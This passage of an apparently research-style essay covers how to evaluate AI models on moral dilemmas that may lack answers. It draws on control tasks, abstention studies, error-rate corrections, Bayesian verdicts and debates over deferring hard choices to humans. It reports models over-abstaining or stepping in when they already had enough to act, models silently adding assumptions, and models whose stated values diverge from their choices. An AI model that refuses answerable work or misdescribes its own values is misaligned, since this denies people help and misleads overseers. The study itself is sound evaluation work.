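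The models rarely said they were assuming anything. Giving credit to answers that stated the best-item rule as an assumption raised the highest score only to 23%. Retelling the ranking as a story about someone who likes pizza most and then sushi didn't help the two models that Hosseini and colleagues tried it on. When the models could write code, they wrote their assumption into the program.

So four models from three companies converged, almost every time, on answers to questions that had none.

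In the structural tasks, the models had to find an arrangement that met a strict condition. In one task, each person owned a house, and the model had to reassign the houses so that no group could trade their original houses among themselves and make at least one member better off and none worse off. With ten people, GPT-5.2 solved every solvable problem and recognised 80% of the unsolvable ones when the instructions said it could report that no solution existed. When the instructions didn't say this, the figures fell to 77% and 20%.

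On larger problems, the same instruction could make a model look much better than it was. In the hardest matching task, at size 30, GPT-5.2 correctly reported no solution for 97% of the unsolvable problems. But it solved none of the solvable ones, and for 93% of them it returned no usable matching.

Both kinds of question differ somewhat from morally indeterminate ones. A person whose ranking is incomplete may still have a preference between the two bundles, and "no solution exists" is a determinate answer, like "every option is wrong" in a strict dilemma. The controls measure how well a model notices that something is missing or impossible. A model needs this skill to recognise moral indeterminacy, but the skill may not be enough.

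### Offering "not enough information" as an answer

In another task, the models received 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to say which of two items ranked higher. For the determined questions, the model had to follow a chain of length nine. Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in open-ended form, and again as multiple choice with an option for not having enough information. The table below shows the share of correct answers.

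| Model | Determined, open | Undetermined, open | Determined, with option | Undetermined, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The option to call a question undetermined fixed Gemini's mistakes with no drawbacks. Claude had never called a question undetermined before, but it then overused the option on questions that had an answer.

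GPT-5.2 made a different mistake. It was always right on chains of length three and right 80% of the time at length five, but on longer chains it tended to stop searching too early and conclude that the items couldn't be compared. It treated a question beyond its ability as a question without an answer. Anyone sorting moral dilemmas could make the same mistake, and only hard control questions with known answers will reveal it.

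A model may learn to give up on questions that certainly have answers, which is another reason to keep "there is no answer" and "I can't tell" as separate options. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model now declined most of the problems. That is good behaviour, but all the problems had answers, so a researcher who took each refusal as a sign of indeterminacy would be wrong.

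### Newer models, and a different mistake

All four models in the August study are now well behind the best. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in October, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one type of task, a group is choosing an apartment and the model doesn't know how one person would rank two of the options. If the same apartment is best either way, the model should choose it. If the best choice depends on the missing preference, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the group's requirements, the model should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

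Astra made the right decision in 93% of 4,320 tasks, but got both halves of a matched pair right only 86% of the time. Of its 321 mistakes, 303 came on tasks where it already had enough to act, as did 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551. The older models had committed too readily when comparing bundles, whereas these mostly intervened when they didn't need to. The tasks are too different to show that newer models have become more cautious in general, but they do show the value of controls in which something is missing but makes no difference.

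The wording of the instructions also changed the decisions. When Li and colleagues spelled out what an answer had to contain, Astra's score on pairs rose from 86% to 89%. When they also asked for evidence, such as the best choice under each possible preference, the score rose to 95%. Error rates therefore depend on both the model and the form of the question, so researchers should use the same form for the controls and the dilemmas.

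In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, always with the option to abstain. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer and one with a fourth wrong answer in its place. A model makes a *false abstention* when it abstains though the correct answer is there, and a *false commitment* when it chooses a wrong answer though the correct one is missing.

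| Model | Abstained with the right answer present | Abstained with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Across all eight models, removing the answer raised abstention by only about five points on average. Astra abstains a lot in general, so the right-hand column alone could make it look better at spotting missing answers than it is. Software wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some labels may be wrong, which could make the models look less sensitive than they are.

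### "Equal" and "depends" in moral dilemmas

In January 2026, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues tried similar options on moral questions in *Mind the Gap*. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more, and had them choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Sometimes the models had to pick a side, and sometimes they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

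When allowed to, models gave one of the extra answers in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. In the dilemmas, Llama models still mostly picked a side, the small Gemma model answered "equal preference" about 70% of the time, and some of Mistral's small models hardly ever picked a side.

The researchers then measured the correlation between the order of values each model stated and the order its choices implied. When a large Llama model had to pick a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could decline the abstract comparisons but not the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7, presumably because only its firmer preferences were left. When models could decline both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because so few choices remained to build a ranking from. So a forecaster could report that a model's values were fairly coherent or not coherent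 at all, depending on which answers the model was allowed to give.

This study had no control cases, so we can't tell when the models were right to decline. Of the two extra answers, "equal preference" means a tie, while "depends" usually means that the question leaves out some detail. Neither clearly means that a fully described dilemma has no answer. Including some dilemmas with obvious answers would at least have shown which models answer "depends" to everything.

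### From control results to error rates

Suppose that a sorting method gives these invented results on 200 controls:

| | Method says "has an answer" | Method says "no answer" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 determined controls | 80 | 20 |
| 100 undetermined controls | 30 | 70 |

The method wrongly classifies 20% of the questions that have answers as having none, and detects 70% of those that have none. Its accuracy is 75%, but that figure can't be used to correct its results.

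Now suppose that the same method labels 300 of 1,000 moral dilemmas "no answer". If q is the share that really are indeterminate, f the false alarm rate and d the detection rate, the share it labels "no answer" should be

p = dq + f(1 − q)

and so

q = (p − f) / (d − f) = (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.2

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction for imperfect tests, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI models that grade other models. It estimates q, which we can't work out from a model's score on a mixed test.

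By this estimate, 200 of the dilemmas are indeterminate. The method identifies 140 of them and misses 60, and it wrongly labels 160 of the other 800 "no answer". So more than half of the 300 dilemmas with that label have an answer. The other label is much more reliable, since 640 of the 700 dilemmas labeled as having an answer do have one.

With only 100 controls of each kind, a test that raises 20 false alarms could easily have a true false-alarm rate of 12% or 28%, and the estimate of q would then be 31% or 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when a test is barely better than chance, because d − f is then close to zero. If we used Astra's abstentions on the Arctic questions as a test, d − f would be only 0.111. An abstention rate of 68% on a new set would then imply that 45% of its questions had no right answer on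 offer, and a rate of 72% would imply 81%.

### Whether formal controls resemble moral cases

The main objection is that roses and house swaps are nothing like moral dilemmas. A model might be very good at working out what follows from a list of comparisons and still be unable to tell whether morality settles a case. If so, the error rates measured on the controls would not apply to the dilemmas. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the correction conditional on having enough controls that represent the target cases.

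A medical test can also look better than it is if researchers try it only on people who are clearly ill or clearly well. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* traces this observation to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* illustrates the effect by removing 241 borderline blood samples from a study of COVID antibodies and analysing only the 615 clear-cut ones. Error rates from tidy logical puzzles could be similarly misleading when used to sort moral dilemmas. Lengthening the chain, without changing the subject, raised GPT-5.2's error rate on determined questions from zero to 83%.

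Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found a method that looked much better on one set of controls than on another. He gave five fairly small models questions with and without answers. The models' confidence in their answers barely distinguished questions they had got wrong from questions that had no answer, which is the distinction that matters here. But a simple classifier that used the models' internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

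A program that used only the words in each question scored 0.87. The two kinds of question differed in vocabulary and subject, so much of the apparent success could have come from wording. On real Reddit questions, some of which rested on a false assumption, the word-counting program fell to 0.59 and the internal classifier to between 0.69 and 0.73, so a real but much weaker signal remained. Researchers should run a word-counting program on their own controls before trusting any result from them.

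### Controls with moral content

Controls built from moral questions are more like the target. The easiest ones have an obvious answer. In one MoralChoice scenario, for example, a surgeon can either follow the correct procedures or make a critical mistake. Dickerson and colleagues used pairs of kidney patients in which one was better placed on every listed attribute, and people usually agreed more than 90% of the time. The AI models closely matched people on these pairs but often went against the majority when the attributes conflicted. Doing well on obvious cases is therefore weak evidence of doing well on contested ones.

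An option that everyone affected prefers is another good candidate, and Libert and colleagues already include this among their conditions for a competent model. A few moral theories might object, for instance if the preferences rest on false beliefs, but the question can rule that out. We can make the control hard by hiding the answer in a lot of detail. Suppose two schedules list operation dates for 200 patients in different orders. One schedule gives 40 patients earlier dates and nobody a later one, and all the patients prefer it or don't mind. Evaluators with two minutes would probably split over which schedule is better. The question would then be beyond their judgment, even though we built it to have an answer that almost any moral view would accept.

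It is much harder to build a moral question that we know has no answer. If we change the schedules so that 20 patients gain and 20 lose, we get a dilemma, but it may still have a correct answer. Borderline cases such as Case B are the best natural candidates, but epistemicists would say that even those have answers.

We can get closer by asking what an incomplete rule settles. Imagine a relief charity whose charter has only two provisions for ranking projects. If two projects start at the same time, the one that saves more lives ranks higher. If two projects save equally many lives, the one that starts sooner ranks higher.

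| Project X | Project Y | What the charter settles |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 50 people, starts in March | Saves 40 people, starts in June | X ranks higher |
| Saves 50 people, starts in June | Saves 40 people, starts in March | Nothing |

Only the dates are swapped. A judge who ranks X higher in the second row because it saves more people has added their own rule, as the models did with bundles. The test uses suitable material to check whether judges resist the temptation to add rules. But it shows only whether a judge can recognize when a charter gives no answer, and morality may still give one.

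Even if we distrust every control of the "no answer" kind, those with answers are still useful. They give us the false alarm rate, and a method can't detect more than 100% of indeterminate dilemmas. Setting d to 1 in the formula gives the lowest possible value of q:

q ≥ (p − f) / (1 − f)

If a method labels 30% of dilemmas "no answer" and has a false alarm rate of 20%, at least 12.5% of the dilemmas must be indeterminate. This holds only if the method raises false alarms as often on dilemmas that have answers as on the controls. If those dilemmas are harder than the controls and their false alarm rate is 30%, the minimum falls to zero. It is therefore worth making the controls as hard as the dilemmas, even if obvious controls are easier to find.

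## Reach a verdict on each case and score the model accordingly

None of the tests settles Case C alone, but a researcher can use Bayes' rule to combine their results. Suppose that evaluators stay split after getting help, that judges stay torn after a small improvement to one programme, and that several AI models all choose restoring sight. The researcher estimates how likely each result would be if the case were indeterminate, and how likely if it had a determinate answer. The numbers below are illustrative. In a real study, researchers would base them on control cases as far as possible.

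| Result | Chance if indeterminate | Chance if determinate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators still disagree after help | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Judges stay torn after a small improvement | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Models converge | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.286 |

A ratio above 1 favours indeterminacy. We start at even odds and assume that the tests are independent, so that once we know whether the case has an answer, one result doesn't make another more or less likely. We can then multiply the ratios:

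odds of indeterminacy = 1 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.286 = 0.51

probability of indeterminacy = 0.51 / (1 + 0.51) = 0.34

So Case C probably has an answer. But suppose similar training would make the models converge 60% of the time even if there were no answer. The last ratio becomes 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and the probability of indeterminacy rises to 0.61. The case now probably has no answer, even though the evaluators, judges and models did the same things as before. The conclusion switches when the 0.2 in the table reaches about 0.39.

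The two human tests alone would give a probability of 0.64, so with the 60% figure, the models' agreement barely changes the result.

The tests may not be independent either. If people lack one important idea, that could keep both evaluators split and judges torn, and we would be counting the same evidence twice. Leaving out the small-improvement test lowers 0.34 to 0.30 and 0.61 to 0.56. These changes are small, so the verdict on Case C depends mainly on how independent the models are.

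### How much the models' agreement should count

The evidence so far makes 0.6 look more realistic than 0.2. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from American and Chinese companies on 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each action the models could choose expressed one of ten values, such as security or benevolence, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models. Among 47 people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

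Averages can match despite disagreement about individual dilemmas, as with the profiles in Takemoto's study of the Moral Machine. Some of the variety among people is probably noise, since each person answered only about 110 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000. But the models' profiles had a correlation of 0.99 with the average person's, so the models may all have picked up the same common human priorities. That could make them converge in Case C even if it had no answer.

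Discussion between models can make the problem worse. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough numerical estimates. By the formula for effective votes, 30 answers from different models were equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. When copies of one model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed. These were small models answering factual questions, so the exact figures may not apply to Case C. Still, researchers who want to treat convergence as evidence should keep the models from seeing one another's answers.

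### Sort the dilemmas into three groups

It would be a mistake to force Case C, with a probability of 0.34 or 0.61, into either category. Researchers should sort dilemmas into three groups: determinate, indeterminate and unsettled. For example, they could call a dilemma determinate if the probability of indeterminacy is below 10%, indeterminate if it is above 90%, and unsettled otherwise. Case B then belongs in the indeterminate group for anyone who gives epistemicism less than a 10% chance. Someone who gives it more could still score Case B as indeterminate, because no model is likely to find the hidden cut-off soon.

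Researchers should put a dilemma in the determinate group only if they also know its answer from better evidence than a vote. In Case A, before anyone had run the software, we could prove that there was an answer but couldn't have marked a model right or wrong. A dilemma like that should stay in the unsettled group until someone finds its answer.

Suppose that researchers sort 100 dilemmas and find 30 determinate, 20 indeterminate and 50 unsettled. If a model answers 24 of the 30 determinate dilemmas correctly, they can report 80% accuracy on that group. Because the group is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 63% to 90%.

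They can't report a single accuracy figure for all the dilemmas that have answers, but they can give the range it must fall in. If all 50 unsettled dilemmas have answers, the model's accuracy is 30% (24 out of 80) if it gets every one of them wrong and 92.5% (74 out of 80) if it gets every one right. The share of indeterminate dilemmas could be from 20% to 70%. On a conventional test with one arbitrary label for each indeterminate dilemma, a perfect model's expected score would therefore be between 65% and 90%.

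These ranges are wide because the researchers have settled only half of the dilemmas. Suppose new evidence lets them settle 20 more. Six are indeterminate and 14 determinate, and the model was right about 9 of the 14. Its accuracy on the determinate group is now 33 out of 44, or 75%, and its accuracy on all the dilemmas with answers must be between 45% and 85%.

When AI judges grade the unsettled dilemmas, reporting a wide range for the model's score is more honest than reporting a single number, because nobody knows how often the judges are wrong about these dilemmas. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that when judges can give three or more different scores, the scores alone can't always show which of two systems is better. Different assumptions about the judges' errors can fit the same scores and rank the systems in opposite orders.

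### Fit a separate trend to each group

Forecasters should also plot the groups separately, because a single line would mix gains in accuracy with changes in preference. The line for the determinate group can rise to 100%, and every rise means more correct answers. For the other two groups, forecasters can predict which options models will choose, or how often they will leave the choice to a person. If the share of models that choose to restore sight in Case C rises from 50% to 80%, that would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that models had become better or worse.

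The groups will change as evidence comes in, which can create a false trend. In the example, the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 75% when the researchers settled more dilemmas, although the model hadn't changed. This will probably happen often, since the dilemmas that take longest to settle tend to be the hard ones. Researchers can avoid the false trend by rescoring every earlier model on the new list, or by keeping the original 30 dilemmas as a separate series.

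Researchers also shouldn't score a model on a dilemma that its own verdict helped to classify. If five models agree about Case C, and researchers conclude from this that the case has an answer and that the models found it, all five will get full marks simply because they agreed with one another.

### What to do when there is no answer

To score a model on indeterminate dilemmas, we need some idea of how to act well when it is indeterminate what one ought to do. Williams surveys three families of answers and identifies the most promising version of each, but does not choose among them.

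One family of approaches treats indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose again that every exchange rate from 15 to 40 is acceptable in Case C, and that the agency treats these rates as equally likely. The average rate is 27.5, which makes preventing 40 deaths worth 1,100 restorations. The alternative is 1,000 restorations, so the agency should prevent the deaths.

But this makes close choices too easy to settle. If the sight programme helped exactly 1,100 people, helping one more would make it the right choice, yet people would surely still feel torn. Williams draws on Chang for this objection, and adds that it seems odd to keep wondering about a question, or gathering evidence on it, once we know there is no fact to find.

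Another family changes the logic, so that an indeterminate claim might be neither true nor false, both, or true to some degree. Williams tests these ideas with a story about someone who has promised to bring a bower bird something blue. They can bring either a blue spoon or a fork that is somewhere between green and blue. Obviously they should bring the spoon. The most workable versions of "neither" and "both" allow either choice, which makes it hard to explain why the spoon is better.

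Degrees of truth explain it easily, because it is completely true that the spoon keeps the promise but only partly true that the fork does. In Case B, 40 seconds is permissible on 11 of the 21 acceptable cut-offs, so we might say it is 52% true that the parent may look away for that long. The figure is 29% for 45 seconds and 100% for 10 seconds. The parent should look away for 10 seconds if that is enough, and otherwise for 40 rather than 45.

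The last family is Williams's own proposal, mind-making. You may choose any option that isn't determinately wrong, but you have to make up your mind more firmly than when you pick between two equally good options. If you decide that your ambiguous words to Mary were a promise, you also resolve to treat similar words as a promise in future. Then anyone who takes no side on whether you promised has no grounds for criticising your vote.

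You may still feel uneasy, because you could just as easily have decided the other way. Williams thinks this is why a moral person will avoid such decisions when a clearly permissible option is available, and will choose the spoon. In Case C, where neither programme is clearly the right one to fund, a health agency could choose either but would have to apply the same priorities next year.

### Whether the machine should stop and ask

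*Human in the Loop!* (Chang, 2024) proposes that a machine making choices for us should recognise when options are on a par, and then stop and ask a person. This rule applies only to parity. If the options are incomparable, or it is uncertain or indeterminate which to choose, Chang thinks the way they compare always permits a coin toss. For uncertainty, this seems right only when nobody can reduce it. In Case A, the machine should reduce it by counting the kidney exchanges.

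The restriction makes the rule hard to apply to Case C, because the small-improvement test can't distinguish parity from vagueness. If the two programmes are on a par, the machine has to ask, but if Broome is right and the comparison is merely vague, it may toss a coin.

Chang asks because people can settle a hard choice by committing themselves. *Cherwell's Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, gives the example of choosing between law and philosophy. Someone who commits to being a philosopher gains a new reason to be one, although their earlier reasons favoured neither career. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports Chang's reply to the suggestion that a machine could predict the commitment. The machine might predict correctly, but the person wouldn't have committed to anything, and over time the machine's values and the person's would diverge.

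Chang and a team at Oxford have been trying to build this into software. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment system that would flag a hard choice between candidates and ask the hiring committee which values matter most. The committee's answer would settle that choice and adjust how the system ranks later candidates. The project lasted one year and used simplified models, so it is too early to say how well this works.

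Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, objects that stopping often defeats the purpose of delegating. A self-driving car might meet many hard choices on one journey, and handing each of them to the driver would be dangerous. Wang also objects that Chang never explains why machines need to recognise hard choices, when people have long relied on ordinary software that can't. Unlike Chang, Wang thinks it is fine to choose at random between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

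They agree that current systems can't properly identify hard choices. Wang attributes this to AI agents being built to find the best option. Many add up weighted scores, which always makes one option better unless there is an exact tie. Others list every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. That list can include both options in an easy choice, such as between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A language model can generate text calling a choice hard, but Wang regards this as role-playing someone making a decision.

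Wang suggests giving one agent several acceptable sets of weights and having it flag a choice as hard when the sets rank the options differently. In Case C, the sets could use exchange rates from 15 to 40. Their rankings would differ for 1,000 restorations and for 1,010, but all would rank restoring sight to 2,000 people first. This would be a practical way to decide when to ask a person. It wouldn't show that Case C is indeterminate, though, because someone has to choose the range, and the same range could represent uncertainty about a single correct rate.

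According to Wang, once the agent has flagged a choice, it can ask a person, pick at random, or change its own priorities until it prefers one option. Wang knows of no technology that would let an agent revise its priorities as freely as people do, and warns that such an agent might adopt goals we don't share.

If the agent asks, it also has to ask the right person. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Chang's account concerns one chooser, whereas AI systems affect many people with different interests and unequal power. In Case C, the agency's director, blind patients and people at risk of an early death could each commit to a different answer. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give everyone affected a way to object rather than choose for them.

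Wang's point about speed is a good argument against stopping in the middle of a task, but people can make the hard choice in advance. In Wang's own example of liver transplants, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States, discarded those that were worse in every way, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once people have chosen a rule, a computer can rank patients without stopping for a human decision, and it will treat like cases alike, as mind-making requires. Choosing in advance won't help with dilemmas that nobody foresaw, which are the main interest of studies of value generalization.

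### Scoring a model on indeterminate dilemmas

A model can still do badly on an indeterminate dilemma, for example by choosing something clearly wrong, so test designers should list every acceptable option instead of just one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found a similar approach useful for choosing AI systems to grade other AI systems. When human raters had to give a single rating, the AI judges researchers chose performed up to 31% worse than those they chose when raters could mark every rating they found reasonable.

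In Case B, a model shouldn't lose marks for saying that 40 seconds is permissible or for saying that it isn't, but it should lose marks for telling the parent that five minutes is fine. If the parent only needs 10 seconds, the model should say so, for the same reason that one should bring the bower bird the spoon.

The model should also be open about having made a choice. Testers can check whether it says that another option was acceptable and explains what decided the matter. They should compare that explanation with what the model does in other cases, because a model that says it puts fairness first may be describing itself wrongly. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between the values models endorsed in a questionnaire and the values they acted on.

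Finally, the model should treat like cases alike. Testers can give it pairs of dilemmas that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the name of the region where the patients live, and count how often its verdict stays the same. The model may advise two agencies differently if they have publicly committed to different priorities, because that difference is relevant. A model that openly uses a lottery will often give different verdicts in a pair, so testers should instead check whether the odds are the same for both cases.

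Here is what the full report on the 100 dilemmas might look like, with invented results for the last two groups:

| Group | Dilemmas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Determinate | 30 | 24 correct |
| Indeterminate | 20 | 19 choices within the acceptable options; 12 open about the choice; 16 with the same verdict in a matched case |
| Unsettled | 50 | 35 choices made; 15 left to a person |

Averaging these into one score would bring back the original problem, because a model could make up for wrong answers by being open about choices that had no right answer.

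### What each mistake costs

If researchers treat a determinate dilemma as indeterminate, they excuse wrong answers and may train the model to hand over decisions it could have got right. We can call this false deference. Suppose a model answers 90% of a certain kind of dilemma correctly and people answer 55% correctly. For every 100 such dilemmas the model hands over, people will make about 35 more mistakes than the model would have.

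If researchers treat an indeterminate dilemma as determinate, the model learns to present an arbitrary preference as the correct answer, and people who rely on it lose a choice that was theirs to make. One person might hardly notice, but a popular model could push millions of people towards the same option. Chang warns about forced rankings at scale for this reason in Cherwell's interview.

A few sorting mistakes can also change the scores a lot. If three of the model's six errors were on dilemmas that had no answer, its accuracy was 24 out of 27, or 89%. If three dilemmas in the indeterminate group did have answers and the model missed them all, its accuracy was 24 out of 33, or 73%.

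For an unsettled case, we can compare the two risks. Let *p* be the probability that the case is indeterminate. Count a wrong answer as a cost of 1, and taking away someone's choice when there is no right answer as a cost of *c*. If the model has the 35-point advantage from the example, it should ask a person when

*pc* > 0.35(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.34, the model should ask the health agency when taking away the agency's choice is at least 68% as bad as a wrong answer. With *p* at 0.61, that threshold falls to 22%. So the independence of the models affects both what a model should do in Case C and how researchers should score it. But nobody has shown that models have a 35-point advantage over people in cases like this one. If they have no advantage, asking doesn't cause any extra mistakes, and the agency should make the choice itself when there is time to ask.
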